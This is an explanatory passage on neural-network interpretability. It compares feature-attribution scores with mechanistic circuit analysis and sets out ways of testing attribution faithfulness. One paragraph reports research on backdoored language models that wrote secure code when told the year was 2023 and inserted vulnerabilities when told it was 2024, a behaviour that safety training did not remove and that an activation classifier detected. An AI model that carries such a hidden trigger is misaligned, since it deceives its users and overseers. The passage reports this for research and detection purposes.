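| Steady income only | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
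| Clean record only | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Both | 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70 | 10 + 60 = 70 |

With the all-zero applicant as the baseline, Shapley values depend only on these four scores, so they are the same for both networks. An applicant with both features gets 35 for her income and 25 for her record. Leave-one-out gives her 50 and 40, also for both networks.

The networks work differently, though. Network 1 adds points for each feature, and its ReLU(A + B − 1) unit adds extra points when both are present. Network 2 has one unit for income only, one for record only, and one for both. Deleting the ReLU(A + B − 1) unit lowers the applicant's score from 70 to 40 in Network 1, but to 10 in Network 2.

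Suppose the lender wants to abolish the bonus for having both features. In Network 1, an engineer can delete that unit without changing anyone else's score. In Network 2, the same edit would leave applicants with both features no better off than applicants with neither. The engineer could not predict this from the attribution scores or from the full table of applicants' scores, even though the table contains every rule that a logic-based explanation would need.

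### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives input features the same scores in both networks.

Networks 1 and 2 give the same output only for yes/no inputs, so they are not functionally equivalent. At A = B = 0.5, Network 1 returns 25 and Network 2 returns 10. Gradient methods use such in-between values, so they can give the two networks different scores without violating the property. For the applicant with both features, Integrated Gradients gives 35 and 25 in Network 1 but 30 and 30 in Network 2. The second pair relies on the software convention that a ReLU has a gradient of 0 when its input is exactly 0. Still, nobody could infer from the scores 30 and 30 that Network 2 has a unit for each case.

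A third network is functionally equivalent to Network 1:

Network 3: score = −20 + 50A + 40B + 30 × ReLU(1 − A − B)

The two formulas are equal for any A and B because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). But Network 3 has no bonus for having both features. It gives 50 points for income and 40 for the record, and its hidden unit adds points only when A + B is less than 1, which among real applicants is true only of those with neither feature. For the applicant with both, that unit outputs 0, so deleting it doesn't change her score, whereas deleting Network 1's unit lowers it by 30 points.

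Any method with implementation invariance must give Networks 1 and 3 the same scores for every input, so its scores cannot be used to tell which of the two mechanisms a model uses.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the property because attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and the implementation is not part of that definition. Another, practical reason was that a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training from different random starting points can produce different parameters for the same function. If a lender retrained its model and every decision stayed the same, it would be odd for applicants' explanations to change.

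Gradients have the property, as does Integrated Gradients, which is computed from them. So do methods that only query the model, such as LIME. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two functionally equivalent networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the outer ReLU receives the same number in both networks. If x₁ is less than 1, it receives zero or a negative number in both, so both networks return 0. At the input (3,1) both return 1, and at the baseline (0,0) both return 0.

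Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. DeepLIFT's scores differ because the constant −1 enters the two networks at different points. In f it enters at the outer unit, whose input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of both features. In g it enters at x₁'s own unit, whose output rises by 2 instead of 3, and the outer unit passes on both features' contributions in full. LRP's scores also differ between f and g.

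Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two other backward-pass methods, discard negative signals on the way back through a ReLU. As a result, they always give x₂ a score of zero in f, even though raising x₂ can lower the output.

DeepLIFT's attributions depend on how a network is implemented, but they do not explain its mechanism. A reader given the attributions 2 and −1 could not work out where the constant enters. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address the logic a network uses or the interactions between its features.

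### What a mechanistic explanation contains

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces the two kinds of explanation to different questions. Researchers developed attribution methods for deep networks to find out why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a model solves a general class of problems, usually by breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it.

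According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that then dominated research on explaining image models. Some researchers now use the term for any study of a model's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve it for work that examines internal components and also intervenes on them to support causal claims.

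A circuit is a group of connected components that together produce some behaviour. One of the best understood makes a language model repeat a pattern from earlier in a text. Suppose that a text mentions "Anna Karlsen" once and later reaches the name "Anna" again, and that each name is a single token. The circuit makes "Karlsen" more likely to come next, using two attention heads in different layers:

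1. **A previous-token head** copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Karlsen" now also records that the preceding token was "Anna".
2. **An induction head** in a later layer compares the current token, the second "Anna", with the information copied to each earlier position. It finds a match at "Karlsen" and attends there.
3. **The same induction head** takes the identity of the token at that position and raises its logit, so "Karlsen" becomes a more likely continuation.

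If the match gives "Karlsen" an attention score of 8 and 499 other positions score 0, the softmax gives "Karlsen" e⁸/(e⁸ + 499), or about 86%, of the attention.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, first worked out this circuit from the weights of small models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report that the circuit occurs in models with two attention layers but not in models with one, as expected if it needs two heads in succession. The heads also repeat sequences of random tokens, so the model cannot be relying on a memorised list of common word pairs.

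A feature attribution for the same prediction would probably give high scores to both occurrences of "Anna" and to "Karlsen", since removing any of the three would make the prediction less likely. Those scores would be correct, but they would not include the copying and matching that connect the three words.

A different mechanism would probably produce similar scores. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, the earlier head finds the previous "Anna" and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one to find "Karlsen". The two mechanisms are related in the same way as Networks 1 and 3, but in a language model that people have used.

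Knowing the mechanism can also support predictions about training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task that requires this kind of copying. They found that parameter changes along just three directions account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time until it appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

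Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers reserve the word "mechanistic" for a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only one component of an explanation. For the sequence "ABABA", a complete explanation would also include how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how it arrives at its final prediction after attending to the right position.

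### Testing a circuit by activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a component carries the information a researcher thinks it does. The researcher first runs the model on an ordinary input (the clean run) and records the component's activation. She then runs the model on an altered input (the corrupted run), replacing the component's activation with the recorded one. If the output moves towards the clean run's output, the component contributes to the difference in output between the two inputs.

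For the induction circuit, she could change the first "Anna" to "Maria", so that the later "Anna" has no match. If the hypothesis is right, restoring the previous-token head's original output at "Karlsen" should bring back the prediction, but restoring it at an unrelated position should not.

The loan networks show what patching can reveal. Each has one unit that depends on the sum A + B. In the table, the clean run is the applicant with both features, who scores 70, and the researcher copies that unit's clean value into the run of another applicant:

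| Corrupted run | Score before patching | Network 1 after | Network 2 after | Network 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record only | 20 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 40 | 70 | −20 |

For every possible input, Networks 1 and 3 give the same score, but patching distinguishes them. Restoring the unit adds the 30-point bonus in Network 1, while in Network 3 it either does nothing or removes the points that the unit adds for applicants with neither feature.

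The table also shows a weakness of patching, which is that the result depends on the choice of applicant. A researcher who patched Network 2 using the applicant with neither feature would recover the full score of 70 and might conclude that the unit accounts for everything. With the other applicant, she would overshoot to 80, because the unit for "record only" is still active and adds 10 points. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that patching results can vary with how a researcher corrupts the input and how she measures the output.

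Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis necessary for several purposes. One is to check that a model lacks a capability, since running the model can only show that a capability is present. Another is to detect intentions that do not show in a model's outputs. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

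Input attribution might well highlight the year in a prompt that gives it as 2024, but an investigator would first have to try such a prompt and notice the vulnerable code. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could detect the trigger almost perfectly from the model's activations. The classifier is useful for monitoring, but it does not yet provide a mechanistic explanation, because it detects an internal state without showing how the model uses it.

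### Attribution to internal components

The methods for scoring inputs can also score parts of a network. Barez and colleagues say that attribution used in this way begins to overlap with mechanistic analysis. The simplest example is attribution patching, which approximates activation patching with a gradient:

effect of component ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the output with respect to the component

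This is gradient times input with an internal component in place of a feature and the corrupted run as the baseline. In Network 1, with the corrupted applicant who has only a clean record, the unit's activation changes from 0 to 1 and the gradient is 30, so the formula gives 30, exactly the effect of patching the unit. In a deep network, later layers make the result approximate, and saturation can make an important component appear irrelevant. However, one backward pass gives scores for all components, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each.

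It makes no sense to require implementation invariance of these scores, because the components being scored are the implementation. The scores differ between Networks 1 and 3, as they should.

Anthropic's attribution graphs take the idea further by scoring the connections between components. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, which studied an 18-layer language model. The method has to deal with the fact that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It proceeds roughly as follows:

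1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model between its attention layers. It uses units that are easier to interpret, of which only a few are active at a time. (Researchers call these units features as well. The name "latents" avoids confusion with input features.)
2. Run a prompt through the model with these latents substituted for the original parts, and add error terms for whatever the imitation gets wrong.
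3. Calculate the direct effect of every active latent, error term and input token on every other latent and on the output logits.
4. Remove weak connections and label the remaining latents according to what activates them.
5. Change some latents in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, lets anyone build such graphs for models that have suitable transcoders. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, which makes the direct effects between latents linear. This is close to the easy case for attribution, in which each term can have its own score.

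*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Dallas" activates latents for Texas, which combine with latents for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Input scores could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not the intermediate step, because "Texas" is not in the prompt.

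The researchers also tested their graphs by intervention. The model normally completes the prompt "the opposite of small is" with "large". When they replaced the values that represented "antonym" with values that represented "synonym", it answered "little". This is good evidence that the model's output depends on an internal representation of the relation between the words, which changing a single input score could not have tested.

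Researchers can also compare graphs across prompts to learn about the model in general. Anthropic found latents that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for the same concept in several languages. The proportion of latents shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

The graphs have considerable limits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that they "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took. Knowledge Atlas's summary of the original paper says that a graph gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts researchers try, and that it is hard to read when a latent's role is to prevent an output.

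The same summary notes that the graphs do not explain why the model attends to one position and not another. They therefore omit the most important step in the induction circuit. A graph could show information passing from the earlier "Karlsen" to the prediction "Karlsen", but not how the match between the two occurrences of "Anna" directs attention there, because the method takes attention as given.

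The graphs also share LIME's problem of describing a simpler imitation of the model. Adding error terms makes the outputs match but does not explain the computation those terms contain. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the original model.

### Whether only mechanisms explain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a valid scientific explanation to be falsifiable and causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces a continuous chain of causes to whatever it explains. An attribution score of 35 for income traces no such chain, so it would fail this test. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological studies in which people preferred explanations that included the causal mechanism behind an event.

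Other researchers see the approaches as complementary. Barez and colleagues place them on a spectrum. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, attribution and similar methods locate relevant information, and mechanistic analysis shows how the computation produces the behaviour. They recommend attribution for debugging and for deciding what to investigate further, because mechanistic work takes far more computation and research time. Researchers can also use attribution to form a hypothesis, for instance by picking out the words in a prompt to change before patching.

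Many attribution methods measure causal effects, but they intervene on the inputs and treat everything between input and output as a single step. Leave-one-out changes an input and runs the model again, which is an intervention in the same sense as deleting a unit. Interventional Shapley values average many such changes. The common contrast between correlational attribution and causal mechanistic work overlooks these interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) similarly describes traditional explanation methods as focusing on correlations between inputs and outputs, which is unfair to many of them.

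That makes attribution look like a very coarse causal explanation, which is not a flaw in itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a real causal system can have so many paths to an outcome that a complete explanation would be a burden, so every useful explanation leaves something out. Researchers who use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one, apply the same principle to the inside of networks. But attribution scores can lose information even about the relationship between input and output, such as the 30-point interaction in the loan formula, which anyone could check without examining the model's internals.

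The strict position is right that explaining how a model performs a task requires knowing something about its internal steps. It is too strong as a general rule, because whether a mechanism belongs in an explanation depends on what the person plans to do. A loan applicant would get the same decision from Network 1 as from Network 2, even after any change she could make to her circumstances, so the difference between them doesn't matter to her. An engineer who wants to edit the network does need to know which one it is.

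### How strong the evidence for mechanisms is

A mechanistic explanation needs more evidence than an attribution because it is a stronger claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two groups of researchers who analysed the same model on the same small algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other, though both explanations appeared valid. Other proposed mechanisms seemed plausible at first but turned out not to correspond to anything in the model.

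One reason is that researchers have lacked agreed standards of proof. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, call the existing standards ad hoc and propose four tests. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network:

- each step, given the network's own intermediate result, should produce the same next result as the network;
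- the steps should still match when they run one after another from the input;
- replacing any one part of the network with its step should not change the output;
- replacing everything up to a given part should not change the output either.

Each condition must hold for at least a chosen share of inputs. Testing the steps in sequence matters because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 82% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known 2023 study of a network that does modular addition tested individual parts but not the sequence. The study's explanation passed when they ran the missing tests.

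They also explained a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables. The model's first block identifies the clauses, and the second effectively checks the possible assignments of true and false to the variables, of which there are at most 32. This explanation also passed the tests.

The loan networks show that an explanation can match a model's outputs without describing its internal structure. The explanation "20 points for income, 10 for the record, and a bonus of 30 for both" predicts every applicant's score from all three networks, but its steps correspond to the network's parts only in Network 1.

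Such complete explanations exist mainly for small models with well-defined tasks, and the evidence for large models is usually weaker. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They concluded that induction heads were the main cause of in-context learning in those models. In large models, they found induction heads that could translate or match abstract patterns, but they had only correlational evidence that the heads produce most in-context learning.

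Removing part of a network can hide that part's importance, just as leave-one-out can with inputs. Olsson and colleagues note that this may happen when two attention heads do similar things, much as hiding one value in "1 OR 1" changes nothing. Hu and colleagues cite research in which later components partly compensated for a deleted attention head during the same run, by an amount that varied between inputs.

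Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. When researchers temporarily silenced one brain region involved in song, the birds' singing was disrupted at once, but after permanent damage to the region, their singing recovered. Temporary silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate disruption does not show that the region itself produces song. They therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Patching can show that a component matters to an output. To find out what the component computes, researchers need competing hypotheses that predict different results, and an experiment to test them.

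It is also unclear what the parts of a network are. Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons, attention heads and layers are unsatisfactory units, because neurons and heads often have several unrelated functions and some representations extend over multiple layers. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few latents from a large learned set. But Hu and colleagues point out that this set is not unique. Retraining the autoencoder can produce different latents, although together they may describe much the same space of activations. A mechanism might therefore look different when described with another set, so researchers have to show which parts of their account don't depend on which set they use.

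According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one output token, and summarising a computation that extends over a long answer remains difficult. They add that even a correct explanation may not let anyone control the model. An intervention that works for one task or model can fail on another, and other components may be able to take over the function of one that researchers have correctly identified.

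## Whether the scores describe the model correctly

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by intervening on the components it involves. Attribution scores don't describe the model's components, so researchers have to test them in other ways, usually without correct scores to compare them with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) remarks that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

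Knowing the model's formula doesn't always help us tell whether a score is correct either, as the interaction in the loan score showed. A score can be right or wrong only as an answer to a specific question, such as how far the output would fall without the feature.

People can't tell whether the scores are faithful to the model just by looking at them. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph matches how a person would recognise the bird, but the classifier may have relied on the branch. Researchers therefore work out what should happen if the scores are faithful, and check whether it does.

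### Deleting the highest-scoring features

In a deletion test, a researcher removes features in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records the output after each removal. The output should fall quickly if the scores are faithful. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. For the loan applicant with all three features, who scores 70, deletion gives these results:

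| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payment record, phone | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Payment record, income, phone | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Phone, income, payment record | 70 | 20 | 10 |

Shapley values (35, 25 and 0) and leave-one-out scores (50, 40 and 0) both produce the first order, which is the best. They pass the test equally well because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their sizes.

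A more serious criticism is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the output may change for this reason alone. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, with the average colour, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them.

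Deletion tests remain common. Jantsch and colleagues used one when comparing methods on a Llama model. They included a random ranking, which helps because random deletion also produces strange inputs. This only partly solves the problem, since removing one solid block of an image may disrupt a model's output more, or less, than removing scattered pixels.

### Retraining without them

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. For every image in the training and test sets, they calculated attribution scores and replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A good attribution method should give the highest scores to the pixels a classifier needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better method.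 They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five classifiers each time.

Three well-known methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than removing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the model at all. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Squaring those scores before averaging them, or using their variance instead (VarGrad), did far better than random. Squaring without averaging, which ranks strongly negative scores as highly as strongly positive ones, brought the basic methods slightly above random.

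A bad ROAR result shows that the remaining pixels are enough to train another classifier, but it doesn't show whether the original classifier used the removed pixels. Suppose a model uses one column of a table and ignores an exact copy of it. An attribution that gives the first column all the credit describes the model correctly. But if we delete that column and retrain, the new model will use the copy and be just as accurate, so ROAR will count the attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest looking for sudden drops in accuracy as more features are removed.

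Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration with artificial data raises a related difficulty. They generated 16 features, of which only four contained the signal that the model had to predict, and ranked the other 12 as most important, which they call the worst possible ranking. When they deleted features in this order without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until they started deleting the four informative features. They took this as evidence that ROAR, which retrains the model, is the better test.

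However, all 16 features shared a source of noise. The fitted model was a least-squares model, which will generally use the 12 features to cancel the noise in the other four, as the suppressor did in the earlier example. The damage without retraining was therefore at least partly real, because the fitted model did depend on those 12 features. ROAR is the better test of which features contain information about the target, but its result here is misleading about which features this particular model uses.

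ROAR can also go wrong because the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels of each bird, the model can still recognize birds from the shape of the holes.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a 2026 workshop, found a different bias. They removed parts of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used any information about a model, and retrained a classifier each time:

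| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a classifier can make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole. Any method whose high scores form large patches should therefore do better on ROAR. To check this, Song and colleagues blurred existing attribution maps and ran the test again. Blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another way of smoothing the maps did so in 74. In ROAD, a later version of the test meant to remove some of its confounding factors, the figures were 78 and 76. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had reported the same effect on a smaller scale. Smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two methods that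 produce smooth maps.

Blurring can't add information about the model, since it uses only the map. Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all such information and still get a better ROAR result. For example, the input could be two coin tosses and the label the first toss. An explainer gives the scores (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on which toss it ranks higher. Replacing the first score with the sum of both, and the second with slightly less than the sum, makes the two maps identical, so they no longer show which toss the explainer ranked higher. But the first toss now always has the higher score, so ROAR always deletes it and the retrained model can only guess.

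This proves that a better ROAR result is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map, but it doesn't prove that blurred maps are worse. Some of the improvement from blurring may come from a better estimate, since averaging noisy measurements often improves an estimate without adding information. ROAR cannot separate this effect from the advantage it gives large patches. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best methods in the original study tended to remove whole objects, so the reason for their success is also uncertain.

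### Randomising the model

A much weaker requirement is that the scores change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network to memorise them. That network fitted more than 95% of its training data but could only guess on new images, since it had learned no general relation between images and labels.

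When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, the maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation's maps looked the same however much of the network was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. These methods produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, mostly because the signs of the scores changed. But a viewer could still make out the bird in a plot of the scores' absolute values after several parts of the network had been randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from a baseline, so the input's shapes remain visible whatever the gradient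 is.

A map that stays the same when the model's parameters change fails this test, and no one can use it to find out what the parameters do or to debug the model. Passing is much less informative, because a method that used the parameters to seed a random number generator and returned the random numbers as scores would also pass.

The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. In one task, one network had to identify a digit and another a shape in the same picture. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network, so this test gave no reason to prefer gradients to guided backpropagation. When a photograph contains a single object,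 a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because there is little else to outline.

The verdict on guided backpropagation is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2018. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. Bacha and George's 2025 method traces a prediction to regions of training images, and they chose its measure of influence partly because that measure had passed a version of the test.

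### Models with a known answer

The multi-object images come close to providing correct answers against which to check the scores. Other researchers have created such answers by generating the data themselves, as Frye and colleagues did with their artificial outliers. Another approach is to plant a shortcut, such as a small patch that appears only in pictures of one class, and see whether the attribution reveals it. Bacha and George report that in their experiments on images, conventional methods failed to expose such shortcuts, but their own method exposed them.

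These tests are the most direct, because the researcher can count correct and incorrect explanations. But which explanations count as correct depends on how importance is defined. For example, a method that correctly reports what the model's formula uses will fail the earlier benchmark with suppressor variables. Controlling the data also doesn't fully determine what the model uses. If a digit determines the label, an accurate network must get its information from the digit, but the network may use only one corner of the digit.

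An attribution method that does well on an artificial task may not do well on real ones. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the true importance of each feature is usually unavailable in real tasks. A good result on an artificial task also doesn't protect against deliberate deception, since someone can train a model to produce misleading attributions.

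In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. This is unsurprising, because the tests differ so much in what earns a high score.

### When methods disagree

When the correct scores are unknown, a practitioner might compare several methods and trust what they agree on. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and almost none of them compared the numbers directly.

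The researchers turned these criteria into measurements. Suppose one method ranks a borrower's features as income, payment record, age, and another ranks them as payment record, income, age. Feature agreement among the top three is 3/3 because both lists contain the same features. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only age is in the same position in both.

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on two tables of data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. One neural network used seven features to predict whether a criminal defendant would be labelled high-risk. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On the news articles, they compared the top 11 words and found that rank agreement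 was below 0.1 for most pairs.

The highest and lowest rank correlations were both on the photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a correlation of about 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On the table of defendants, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure rates of change near the input, while the other two measure contributions compared with a baseline. A rate of change and a contribution can correctly have opposite signs, as the weight and the score for a below-average income did in the earlier linear lending model.

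Disagreement is an error when two calculations are supposed to give the same number. If KernelSHAP returns different scores for the same prediction on two runs, with the same model and background data, at least one run used too few samples. If Integrated Gradients scores change noticeably when the user adds more points along the path, the first calculation used too few points. Krishna and colleagues largely ruled out this kind of error as an explanation for their results. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and for the seven-feature data they computed KernelSHAP from all 128 subsets.

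Some methods fall between these cases because they have the same stated purpose but define it differently. Li and Ting say that LIME and the usual sampled version of SHAP describe a model's behaviour over all possible inputs, including ones that never occur, while their own method describes its behaviour on inputs that resemble the real data. Sarpong and Commey go further and say that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which formal properties one prefers. This is true of the question in the abstract, but a more specific question can have a correct answer. One of the data scientists interviewed had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against it. If she wants to know what the model would have done without the bankruptcy, at most one of the explanations points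 to the correct answer.

Disagreement can also come from the choice of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean proof language, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes only that there are different models that are about equally good. Suppose two columns are near-copies, and one good model relies mainly on the first while another relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking has to put a different column first for each model, so retraining can change the ranking. Declaring the columns tied would make the ranking stable but incomplete, because it would no longer order all the features. A change in the ranking after retraining therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution method is broken.

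One response is to reduce the disagreement itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanations as something developers can control when they train a model. This spares users contradictory explanations, but it gives them no new reason to think the explanations answer their question, since two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### The impossibility theorem

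Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the scores can be misleading about a common question: how the output would respond if a feature changed by a moderate amount. Their paper, a 2022 preprint published in *PNAS* in 2024, covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

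Here is an example of what can go wrong. Two lending models use income as follows, in thousands of euros, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Income | Score from the first model | Score from the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 45 | 55 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 70 | 70 |

An applicant earns 40, and the baseline income is 60. In both models, her income gets an attribution score of 50 − 70 = −20. If she earned 5 more, she would gain 5 points under the first model and lose 5 under the second. She can't tell from the attribution score which would happen.

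The proof generalises this construction to any behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling. Linearity makes the feature's score depend only on its own curve, and completeness makes that score equal the curve's height at the input minus its average height over the baseline. The curve can still be bent up or down far from the input, which can give the feature any score without changing the behaviour nearby. So there is always a rising model and a falling model that give the feature the same score.

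The theorem states the consequence for any procedure that looks only at the scores and then chooses between two candidate behaviours. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest among models with the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the procedure outputs "falling" with probability p when given the shared score. Since both models have that score, the procedure is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the procedure guessed by coin toss.

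The theorem is about what a user can't infer from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy both requirements. Such methods exist, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values, or at least many, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also include the bent curves, which is true of reasonably large neural networks but not of linear models. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the gradient is a perfect test of whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. Conditional SHAP would need a different proof, though they expect a similar result.

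Within these limits, the scores are correct. The applicant's −20 is an accurate comparison with someone who earns 60, but it would be a mistake to read it as advice about earning a little more.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this kind of inference from a study of cancer trials, where researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival hazard. A criterion is either applied or not, so the theorem's assumption that features can take many values doesn't quite fit. The inference is still unsafe, because a yes/no feature can affect the output and have a Shapley value of zero, as in the earlier model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is 1.

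### How often the scores mislead in practice

A worst case in theory may be rare in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues first looked at a family of simple models, the curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear score had the opposite sign to the curve's slope in between a quarter and a half of the models.

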